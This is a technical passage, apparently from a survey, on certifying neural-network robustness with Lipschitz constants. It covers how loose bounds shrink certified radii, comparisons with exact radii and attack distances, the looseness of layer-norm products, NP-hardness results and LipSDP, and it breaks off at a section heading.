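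In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced each straight line with a bent one made of two segments, which follows the pixel's value more closely. They computed L from the gradients of the transformation and the interpolation, so the bounds remain proven. On a small convolutional MNIST network, this raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. On a CIFAR-10 network, they divided the transformations into smaller ranges, over which a pixel's value is already close to a straight line, and the bent lines added only one percentage point, from 65% to 66%.

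Having few parameters matters because the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Cutting a range of width W into N equal cells gives the required precision when N ≥ LW/(2ε), the same formula as for the flat function. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) used L = 29 for rotations of MNIST images. For a range of one degree, or 0.01745 radians, and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 250 cells. At the same number per parameter, two parameters would require about 64,000 cells and four would require about four billion.

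Their tool, Super-DeepG, actually abandons adaptive search. DeepG has to wait for one evaluation before it can choose the next, whereas a graphics processor can evaluate all the cells of a uniform grid at once. The grid does more evaluations than necessary, but it finishes much sooner. The table compares the two tools on 100 test images per network:

| Images and change | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
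|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift in two directions | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.83 |

The first row shows a speedup of more than 500 times, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The 98% is the maximum possible, because the network classified only 98 of the 100 unrotated images correctly. Super-DeepG reached it by dividing the rotations into one-degree ranges. With six-degree ranges, it certified only 86%, because straight lines fit the pixel values less well.

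Larger networks are still difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images against rotations of up to five degrees, compared with the network's ordinary accuracy of 59%. Since the Lipschitz search has only one parameter here, the gap comes from the lines, the network verifier or images that really are vulnerable.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to camera motion. When a camera moves, the image of a flat object such as a traffic sign or a runway changes by a homography, a transformation that keeps lines straight but can alter angles and proportions. The homography's formula divides by a quantity that depends on the camera's motion, and if that quantity reaches zero, the Lipschitz condition fails. With a focal length of 100 pixels,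 for example, this happens for a pixel 50 pixels to one side of the centre when the camera turns by about 63 degrees. A certifier can therefore compute a valid L only if the range of motion stays away from such points.

Durand and colleagues report running times up to 89% shorter and bounds up to 7% tighter than those from Batten and colleagues' method. Their general formula has twelve parameters, six for the camera's original position and direction and six for the change. They simplify it by considering particular motions, such as a turn left or right, which needs only one parameter.

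## How an overestimated constant shrinks certified radii

The margin certificate evaluates the network only once, so it cannot compensate for a loose Lipschitz bound by running more evaluations, as a search over many inputs can. Overestimating the constant by some factor therefore divides the certified radius by that factor.

### The looseness law

Suppose the certifier uses L̂ = k · L*, where L* is the best Lipschitz constant and k is the looseness factor. The certified radius is then

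m(x) / (√2 · L̂) = (1/k) · m(x) / (√2 · L*).

The last fraction is the tight radius, which the certifier would report if it used the exact constant. Every certified radius is therefore the tight radius divided by k. If the bound is four times the exact constant, a tight radius of 1 becomes a certified radius of 0.25. The same relation holds in other norms, because the factor that replaces √2 appears on both sides.

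If a bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of k, it certifies an image at radius ε only if the image's radius under the exact constant is at least kε. Certified accuracy at ε under the loose bound therefore equals certified accuracy at kε under the exact constant. Brau and colleagues write certified accuracy as the probability that the margin, measured from the true class's score, exceeds √2 · L · ε. Since this threshold depends only on the product of L and ε, doubling the bound has the same effect on certified accuracy as doubling the radius.

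As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a network classifies every test image correctly and its tight radii follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of images with a tight radius above r is then e^(−r), and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 depends on k as follows:

| Looseness factor k | Tight radius needed | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |
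| 4 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 20 | 10 | under 0.01% |

The network and its true robustness are the same in every row.

Published results allow the same calculation with real radii, because papers usually report certified accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are in the ratio 1:2:3. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, a network built to have a small known Lipschitz constant. Its larger CIFAR-10 version reaches 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% at the three radii. If the certifier's constants were all twice as large, certified accuracy at 36/255 would fall from 70.6% to 57.2%, and if they were three times as large, to 42.5%. The 13.4-point drop from doubling the constants is larger than the 9.2-point gain of the best BRONet result at 36/255 over a 2021 network in the same table.

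Looseness can also change which of two networks looks better, even if both bounds are loose by the same factor. AOL, a method from 2022, certifies 64.0% at 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. BRONet certifies more than AOL at the smaller radius but less at the larger one. If both bounds were three times too large, each network's result at 108/255 would become its result at 36/255, and AOL would appear to be ahead there too. In newer work, Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt beats earlier methods on nearly every measure, but still not AOL at 108/255 on CIFAR-10.

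The law for certified accuracy holds only if k is the same for every input, which a single global constant guarantees. With a separate constant for each pair of classes, the bounds may be loose by different factors, and the certified radius is the smallest radius among the pairs. In the earlier example with scores (5, 3, 1), the constants 0.6 and 1.4 gave radii of 3.33 and 2.86, so the certified radius was 2.86. If the first constant were 10% too large, the certified radius would not change. If it were twice as large, the first pair would have the smallest radius, and the certified radius would shrink to 1.67, a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.

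### Why constants alone do not compare networks

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. It multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. For example, a network with a margin of 2 and a constant of 4 has a certified radius of 0.35, as does the rescaled network, with a margin of 20 and a constant of 40. The rescaling only changes the last layer, so the layer-product bound also grows by a factor of 10 and k stays the same.

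Dividing any network's scores by a known Lipschitz bound makes the network 1-Lipschitz but no more robust. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports two 1-Lipschitz networks for CIFAR-10, one with 91.5% ordinary accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, and the other with 74% and 64.3%. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.2 to certify a prediction at this radius, and the first network's margins are smaller.

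A large margin is just as uninformative on its own. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, point out that training for a larger score margin may not move the decision boundary away from the data, for instance when the scores change rapidly near the boundary. The ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. For comparison, they plot a 1-Lipschitz network around a CIFAR-10 image. Its certified radius is about 0.24, which by the certificate formula gives a margin of only about 0.34, one-thirtieth of the ResNet's.

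The margin and the Lipschitz constant are meaningful only as a ratio, and that ratio depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the constant is 255 times smaller and the radius is 255 times larger, although the permitted change to the image is the same.

### Four separate losses

The looseness factor accounts for only part of the gap between the certified radius and the true radius. Take a network with two classes, and let r be the true radius at x. Let L_local be the best Lipschitz constant of the scores within distance r of x, and L_gap the best constant of the score difference in the same region. Then

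r / certified radius = (L̂/L*) · (L*/L_local) · (√2 · L_local/L_gap) · (L_gap · r/m).

Each factor is at least 1 and corresponds to one loss:

1. The computed bound exceeds the exact global constant. This factor is k.
2. The global constant covers steep regions far from x.
3. One constant for the whole list of scores assumes that the top score falls while its rival rises equally fast.
4. The score gap does not close at its maximum rate all the way from x to the boundary.

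Suppose the margin is 2 and the true radius is 0.6. The certified radius improves as follows with better constants:

| Constant used | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Global upper bound | 30 | 0.047 |
| Exact global constant | 10 | 0.141 |
| Exact local constant | 5 | 0.283 |
| Exact local constant of the score gap | 5 | 0.400 |

The certified radius is 12.7 times too small, the product of four losses with factors of 3, 2, 1.41 and 1.5. Better computation can in principle remove the first three without changing the network. The last comes from the shape of the score function, so it remains even when every constant is exact.

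Measurements by Leino and colleagues indicate the size of the first two losses in networks trained for certification. For their CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound on the global constant was 15.8 and the lower bound was 11.0, so k was at most 1.44. For Tiny-ImageNet, they were 12.5 and 5.9, so k was at most 2.1. The lower bounds on the local constants were much smaller, averaging 3.7 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for Tiny-ImageNet. Going by these averages, the first two losses together are a factor of at most 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Tiny-ImageNet. The losses may be smaller, because the true local constants may be well above their lower bounds.

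A local bound that is fast to compute may recover little of this. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied its local bound to a CIFAR-10 network that an earlier method had already trained for certification, and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 51.3% to 51.8%. The bound still multiplies layer norms, after removing units that cannot become active near the input, so it can remain well above the exact local constant.

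### Certified radii compared with exact radii

To measure all four losses together, one needs the true radius, which a solver can find exactly for small networks. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEVIS*, did this for three-layer ReLU networks that predict how to distribute power in a small electricity grid. The networks have three inputs and three outputs, and the outputs must stay below a limit. The true radius is therefore the distance to the nearest input that breaks the limit, rather than one that changes a predicted class. The inputs are around 100, so the radii are much larger than those for images:

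| Norm | Radius from layer-product bound | Exact radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4.52 | 16.24 | 3.6 |
| l1 | 4.80 | 47.28 | 9.9 |
| l2 | 12.88 | 28.12 | 2.2 |

Much of the l1 gap is avoidable even with the layer-product bound. The l1 length of a change is never smaller than its Euclidean length, so a Euclidean certificate of 12.88 also certifies an l1 radius of 12.88, provided both figures refer to the same input and network. With three inputs, it also certifies an l-infinity radius of 12.88/√3, or 7.4. These conversions reduce the ratios to 3.7 for l1 and 2.2 for l-infinity. Chehade and colleagues' formula for the layer-product radius also includes the √2 from the Euclidean classification certificate. A limit on a single output does not need this factor, so the layer-product radii could perhaps be 41% larger.

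### Certified radii compared with attacks

For larger networks, computing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example takes too long, so researchers compare certified radii with the distances at which attacks succeed. An attack may miss the nearest adversarial example, so this comparison can overstate the gap between the certified radius and the true one.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) compared certified radii and attack distances with the exact l-infinity radius on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. The attack's average distance was 4% above the exact radius for the two-layer network and 19% above it for the three-layer network. Fast-Lip, a local Lipschitz method, certified radii that were 2.9 and 4.8 times smaller than the exact values, respectively. Most of the gap between the certified radius and the attack distance on these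 networks therefore came from the certificate.

The same paper tested ordinary networks with up to seven layers. For each of 100 test images, it picked a wrong class at random and measured the distance needed to reach that class, so these distances are larger than the true radius, which allows any wrong class. The table gives average Euclidean distances. The fourth column is the largest average that any of the paper's certified methods achieved:

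| Dataset and layers | Units per layer | Layer product | Best certified | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 | 1,024 | 0.402 | 0.752 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 | 1,024 | 0.102 | 0.497 | 2.039 |
| MNIST, 4 | 1,024 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 1.892 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 2,048 | 0.0033 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 2,048 | 0.0108 | 0.041 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.059 | 0.973 |

The exact distance lies between the values in the last two columns, so we can bound how much the layer product underestimates it. The layer product's average radius is too small by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.7 for the two-layer MNIST network, and between about 200 and 3,400 for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

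Local bounds did not always help. On the four-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lip certified a radius of only 0.065, compared with 0.177 from the global layer product. The exact local constant cannot exceed the global one, but Fast-Lip computes an upper bound on the local constant. It finds the steepest possible slope for each pixel separately and combines these slopes, although they may never occur together.

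Training for certification makes the gap much smaller. The BRONet paper ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on a medium-sized version of the network. In each pair below, the first number is certified accuracy and the second is accuracy under attack, both in percent:

| Radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 81.1 | 54.3 | 41.0 |
| 36/255 | 69.9 / 76.1 | 40.0 / 47.3 | 29.2 / 36.3 |
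| 72/255 | 55.3 / 69.7 | 28.7 / 41.0 | 19.7 / 31.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 / 62.6 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 12.3 / 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows from 6 points at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. The looseness law suggests that a constant factor between the radii can explain this growth, even if the certificates don't get worse at larger radii. Certified accuracy at 36/255 (69.9%) is almost the same as accuracy under attack at 72/255 (69.7%), so the attack needs about twice the radius to have the same effect. Interpolating between the other figures also gives a factor of about two. The factor is about 2.1 for CIFAR-100 and about 2.5 for Tiny-ImageNet at all three radii.

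These factors compare whole test sets, not individual images, and they combine all four losses with any failures of the attack. They are still far smaller than the factors for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the previous table.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found a similar widening in Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. The paper gives three reasons. First, its bounds are tight at small radii, but robustness at larger radii would require less accurate networks. Second, the output changes that the certificate allows for become less achievable as the radius grows. Third, the attacks may have missed the worst case.

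### What a failed certificate means

A failure to certify is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. If L̂ is large enough, every input fails certification at a given radius, however robust it is. Huang and colleagues certified none of the test images for an ordinarily trained MNIST network at radius 1.58, but the network classified 45.4% of them correctly under PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient in small steps. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 36/255, certified accuracy was 0% and accuracy under attack was 41.2%. A stronger attack might lower both accuracies under attack, but the failed certificates are no reason to expect that.

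Huang and colleagues report that, for one of their own CIFAR-10 networks, the global bound certified 51.0% of the test images at 36/255. The network misclassified another 35.2% under attack, including 29.3% that it misclassified without any attack. That left 13.8% undecided. The local bound raised certified accuracy to 54.3%, so 3.3% of the test images were robust even though the global bound had failed to certify them. For the remaining 10.5%, the attack failed and the local bound could not certify robustness.

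## Why multiplying layer norms overestimates, and why exact values are hard to compute

For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in the attack comparison, the layer-product bound gave an average certified radius at least 200 times too small. The product can be loose even when every layer's norm is exact, because it doesn't account for whether one layer's output lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. An algorithm can compute the network's exact Lipschitz constant, but unless P = NP, none can do so in polynomial time for every network.

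### Deriving the bound

The layers' constants multiply to an upper bound because two consecutive layers g and h, with constants L_g and L_h, satisfy

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ L_h · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L_h · L_g · ‖x − x′‖.

In a ReLU network with K layers, only the weight matrices affect the product, so the layer-product bound is

L̂ = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W_i‖ is the spectral norm of the i-th weight matrix.

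The bound takes little compute because it needs only one spectral norm per layer. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) extended it to any function that software can differentiate automatically. Their algorithm, AutoLip, multiplies Lipschitz constants along a chain of steps and adds them where branches meet. For ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − w · sin x|, with w positive, it gives 1/2 + (1/2 + w) = 1 + w, which is the exact constant.

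The bound is also exact for short pieces of a network. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that a single layer with a typical square weight matrix reaches its bound, because some input puts every unit at its steepest point. When a second linear layer follows, the product is exact only if the signal that the first layer stretches most reaches the second layer in the direction that the second layer stretches most.

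### Ten blocks that change nothing

The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its exact Lipschitz constant is 1. A two-layer network can compute it by mapping x to (x, −x), applying ReLU to each entry, and subtracting the second result from the first. Each weight matrix has entries 1 and −1 and therefore spectral norm √2, so multiplying the layer norms gives a bound of 2.

Ten such blocks in a row still output x, but the bound doubles with each block. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class. At x = 2 the decision boundary is at 0, so the true radius is 2. The exact constant certifies all of it, and the layer product certifies much less:

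| Blocks | Exact constant | Layer-product bound | Certified radius at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.00195 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000019 |

If both units of a block were on at once, the slope would be 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 2. This never happens, because one unit is on only when x is positive and the other only when x is negative. The product of the layer norms still allows for this case because the norms contain no information about when each unit is on.

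### Four causes of looseness

Kuang and colleagues trace the looseness to four causes, and each has an example small enough to check by hand.

A dead neuron is a unit whose output is the same for every input. For example, let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, so z is always 0. The exact Lipschitz constant from x to z is therefore 0, but multiplying the layer norms gives a bound of 1000 × 1000 = 10^6.

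It can be much harder to tell whether a unit is dead. For example, a unit might multiply changes by a million when an earlier unit's value lies between 5 and 6, and have a constant output otherwise. The network's Lipschitz constant may then depend almost entirely on whether any input can bring the earlier unit into that range. To find out, a certifier has to work out which values the earlier layers can produce, which is itself a hard verification problem.

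Biases determine where each unit is steep, so they can change a network's Lipschitz constant, but they do not appear in the product of layer norms. For example, a network might have 100 ReLU units that each receive x plus a bias, and an output that alternately subtracts and adds their values. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 10, so the bound is 100 whatever the biases are. If every bias is 1, the units cancel in pairs and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, each of the 50 pairs has a slope of −1 for x between −1 and 1, so the constant is 50.

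The same thing happens with smooth activation functions. With 50 pairs of the form tanh(x) − tanh(x + t), the bound is again 100, but the Lipschitz constant is 0 for t = 0 and at least 29 for t = 1. With sine units, the bound can be exact or infinitely loose. It is 2 for both sin(x) + sin(x), which has constant 2, and sin(x) + sin(x + π), which is always zero. Any method that ignores biases must give a bound that holds for the worst ones. The identity block has no biases, but its bound is loose for a similar reason, because its two units are never steep at the same input.

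Rescaling a ReLU unit can loosen the product bound without changing the network's function. Multiplying the unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so dividing its incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has an exact Lipschitz constant of √2. Its weight matrices have norms 1 and √2, so the bound is exact. After the first unit is rescaled this way, the first matrix still has norm 1, because the second unit is unchanged, but the second matrix has norm just over 1,000. The bound is now about 707 times too large.

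Tobler and colleagues halved one layer's weights and doubled the next layer's. This scaled all units equally, so the product of the layer norms stayed the same. Scaling units unequally can change the product, and Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large layer-product bound. The bound therefore depends on the choice of weights as well as the function they compute, and a certifier can lower it by searching for a better scaling.

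Multiplying layer norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant when the weight matrices have large condition numbers. A matrix's condition number is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest nonzero one. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the next divides it by 10, and both leave the second coordinate unchanged. With no activation between them, the two layers compute the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Their norms are 10 and 1, so the bound is 10.

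Kuang and colleagues study this case for any number of square matrices whose product is the identity. They prove that the bound is exact only if every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. The key step is that if W is the last matrix, the others multiply to its inverse, so the product of all the norms is at least ‖W‖ · ‖W⁻¹‖, which is W's condition number.

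For networks with activations between the linear layers, Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much the layer product overestimates when the layers are poorly aligned. Suppose each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random and independent across layers. A ReLU layer can switch coordinates off, but it cannot rotate the signal towards the direction the next layer stretches most. In a wide network, even the best choice of coordinates passes on only about 1/π of the signal in that direction. The layer product is then too large by a factor of at least about π for each activation layer, or about 100 for five linear layers. This is only a rough guide for trained networks, where the directions are not random and one direction rarely dominates so completely.

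### How loose the bound is in practice

To measure the looseness, one needs a good value for the exact constant. Scaman and Virmaux obtained one by training networks with only two inputs and 20 units per layer, and then searching a fine grid for the steepest point:

| Linear layers | Layer-product bound | Steepest slope on the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.10 | 19 |
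| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From 4 to 10 layers, the bound grew almost 600-fold, while the measured slope less than tripled. The slope was measured on a grid, which can miss the steepest point, so the ratios of bound to slope may be slightly too high.

The comparison is less certain for larger networks. On a ten-layer convolutional network for MNIST, the bound was 4.5 million and the steepest slope that random search found was 108. The ratio is about 42,000, but it may overstate how loose the bound is, because random search had missed much of the steepness even in the two-input networks. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the bound was 36 million. Scaman and Virmaux thought this was probably well above the true constant, but had nothing to compare it with.

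Kuang and colleagues cite looseness factors from about 10² to more than 10^20. The lower figure comes from experiments by Zhang, Weng and colleagues in 2018, and the higher one from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), whose experiments included deep networks with 100 units per layer. The factor can get this large without any single layer being unusual. If each layer multiplies it by 2.5, it reaches 10^20 after about 50 layers.

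### What an exact computation involves

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, no unit switches on or off, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the gradient does not change. The exact Lipschitz constant of a network with one output is therefore the length of the longest gradient over all the pieces. An algorithm could find it by listing the pieces and computing the gradient of each.

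A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most about 5,000 pieces. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, it can have up to 2^100, or about 10^30, one for each combination of units that are on and off.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) presents LipMIP, a method that computes exact local constants for l1 and l-infinity distances without listing every piece. LipMIP gives each unit an on/off variable and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which can often rule out many combinations at once. On networks with 60 hidden units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, it took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds.

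The layer product was 3.1 times the exact value on the digit networks and 11 times the exact value on ten-input networks trained on artificial data. Part of the excess came from converting between norms and from comparing a global bound with a local constant. CLEVER, the sampling method, was 37% too low on the digit networks and 28% too high on the others. A radius based on the low estimate would be about 1.6 times the radius that the exact constant certifies.

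The computed gradient of a ReLU network can also be wrong. The expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, computes a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this error cannot occur for almost all choices of weights. The exceptions are networks in which too many units switch at the same input, as both units of the identity block do at x = 0.

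### Why exact values are NP-hard to compute

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. Computer scientists usually treat such algorithms as fast and all others as slow. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Those problems include many famous ones, such as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody has found a fast algorithm despite decades of trying. The conjecture that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm is written P ≠ NP.

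Scaman and Virmaux proved that the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If such a network sums the outputs of its hidden units, its gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units. When the weight vectors of all the hidden units are linearly independent, any subset of units can be active, so computing the constant means finding the subset whose weight vectors add up to the longest vector.

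For example, take two units with weight vectors (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The first vector has length 2, while the second vector and the sum of both, (1, 1), each have length 1.41. The exact constant is therefore 2, reached when only the first unit is on, while the layer product is 3.24. The number of nonempty subsets to compare grows from three for two units to about 10^15 for 50 units. The proof shows that a fast way to choose the best subset would also solve a quadratic optimisation problem known to be NP-hard.

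### Why approximations are hard too

A certifier can often tolerate an approximate constant, say one that is 10% too large. But Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a crude approximation in the l1 and l-infinity norms. If writing down the network takes N symbols, no such algorithm can always come within a factor that grows like N^0.9, or like any other power of N below 1. N^0.9 is about 250,000 when N is a million, although the theorem concerns growth with N and not any particular network. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of its variables.

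*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) explains why approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor, however large, is NP-hard for networks with three linear layers, in every lp norm. The paper converts a puzzle about people into a network. The puzzle is to choose one person from each of several teams so that all the people chosen know one another, which is NP-hard when the number of teams can grow.

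1. Give each person a number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which all pairwise sums are different. The sum of two people's numbers then identifies the pair.
2. Build a two-layer network with one input per team. For each input, a narrow spike adds up to 1 if the value is close to the number of someone on that team. For each pair of inputs, another spike adds up to 1 if their sum is close to the sum for two people who know each other.
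3. The output can reach 3 + 3 = 6 if a suitable trio exists, and never exceeds 5 otherwise. Subtract 5, so that the output is positive somewhere exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
4. Pass the result through one more ReLU. If there is no solution, the network outputs 0 everywhere and its constant is 0. If there is one, the output varies and the constant is positive.

An algorithm that is always correct to within some factor must return 0 when the Lipschitz constant is 0 and a positive number otherwise, so it would solve the puzzle however large the factor. The ReLU in step 4 is a dead neuron exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so dead neurons, the first of the four causes, are enough to make every fast method fail on some networks.

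The known hardness result is weaker for two-layer networks. Froese and colleagues use a related construction to extend the NP-hardness of exact computation to every lp norm. For three teams, the Lipschitz constant in this construction is at least 288 if a trio exists and at most 280 otherwise, so an estimate that could be off by 5% would not reliably show whether one exists. A fast algorithm can also tell whether a two-layer network is zero everywhere, which no fast algorithm can do for three layers unless P = NP.

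### Few inputs do not always help

The number of flat pieces depends strongly on the number of inputs, but listing them all can be slow even when there are only a few inputs. For a network with d inputs, ℓ linear layers and n units per hidden layer, Froese and colleagues show that it takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. This is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent grows with both. With 100 units per layer and three linear layers, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 10^4 for one input, 10^8 for two and 10^16 for four.

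They also prove that this brute-force method is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. In that case, any exact algorithm that works on all networks with a fixed number of layers has a running time whose exponent grows at least in proportion to d, the number of inputs. Better algorithms may still reduce the constant in the exponent, which can matter a great deal in practice.

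Depth can make the problem hard even with a single input. Li, Liu and You (2026) prove this in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, a paper mainly about optimisation problems in control, using a network that repeatedly folds the interval from 0 to 1. Each fold sends x to 2x in the left half and to 2 − 2x in the right half, and needs only two ReLU units. After n folds the graph is a sawtooth with 2^n linear pieces, while the size of the network grows only in proportion to n.

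Each piece can stand for one way of setting n variables to true or false. Further layers count how many conditions hold from a list, where each condition has the form "this variable or that one has the required value". On each piece, the steepest slope is 2^(n+1) times the number of satisfied conditions. With three variables, for example, a setting that satisfies five conditions has a steepest slope of 16 × 5 = 80. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2^(n+1) times the largest number of conditions that any setting can satisfy.

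Approximating that number to within a factor below 22/21, or about 1.05, is NP-hard, so the same holds for the Lipschitz constant of deep networks with one input. Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant for such networks to within any factor unless P = NP. Both proofs require the number of layers to grow. With one input and a fixed number of layers, listing the pieces takes polynomial time.

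### What the hardness results imply

These theorems concern methods that must work on every network. If P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time method has an unlimited looseness factor on some networks with three or more layers, including some whose output is constant. This applies to the layer product and also to semidefinite programs, which give much tighter bounds. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the computation semidefinite programs require still limits their use on large networks.

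The theorems do not show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. The proofs use networks with carefully placed spikes that encode a puzzle, and nothing in ordinary training favors such spikes. The theorems also do not rule out exact answers for small networks, which LipMIP computes, or fast algorithms for restricted types. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the l1 constant of input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative. For l-infinity distances, the running time for these networks is exponential only in the number of inputs. The Euclidean constant remains NP-hard to compute even for this type, since a network that adds up its hidden units is input-convex.

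A designer can also choose a network for which the product of layer norms is a tight bound. Large networks can usually represent nearly the same function with many different weights, and Kuang and colleagues argue that penalizing the product during training leads to weights for which the bound is tight. Leino and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for certification, and its looseness factor was at most 1.44 even though its bound came from multiplying layer norms.

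## Tighter upper bounds and what they cost

The layer product uses only the norm of each layer. Tighter bounds use more information, such as how steep the activation functions can be, the biases, or the input being certified. Most experiments with these methods report a smaller bound but do not certify any inputs. For a given network and norm, though, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so a bound two thirds as large gives radii 1.5 times as large.

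### Using the slopes of the activations

The slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by v, its output therefore changes by some s between 0 and v, which we can write as a quadratic inequality:

s · (v − s) ≥ 0.

The layer product uses only the weaker fact that a ReLU's output changes by no more than its input, which would also allow the output to fall when the input rises. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two units that share an input, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). Both outputs move in the same direction as x, so the worst case is that the first unit responds fully and the second not at all, which gives a bound of 3. If each output could move in either direction, the bound would be 3 + 2 = 5, and the layer product gives 5.1.

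To prove the bound of 3, let a be the change in x, and let s₁ and s₂ be the changes in the two outputs. The slope inequalities are s₁(3a − s₁) ≥ 0 and s₂(2a − s₂) ≥ 0. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

9a² − (s₁ − s₂)² = 2 · s₁(3a − s₁) + 3 · s₂(2a − s₂) + (3a − s₁ − s₂)² + s₂².

No term on the right can be negative, so the difference s₁ − s₂ is at most 3 times as large as a.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in 2019, automates the search for such proofs. It looks for a multiplier for each unit (here 2 and 3) and the smallest constant (here 9, the square of 3) for which the sum of the remaining terms is never negative. This sum is a quadratic expression, so the condition holds exactly when its matrix of coefficients is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues). Minimising a constant under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard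 solvers can handle. For a deep network, the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit.

LipSDP has three versions. One uses a multiplier per unit, and another uses a multiplier per layer, which is faster but looser. The third, LipSDP-Network, is the tightest, but Pauli and colleagues found a counterexample in which its result was not an upper bound, so a certifier can use only the other two.

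### Splitting the problem by layer

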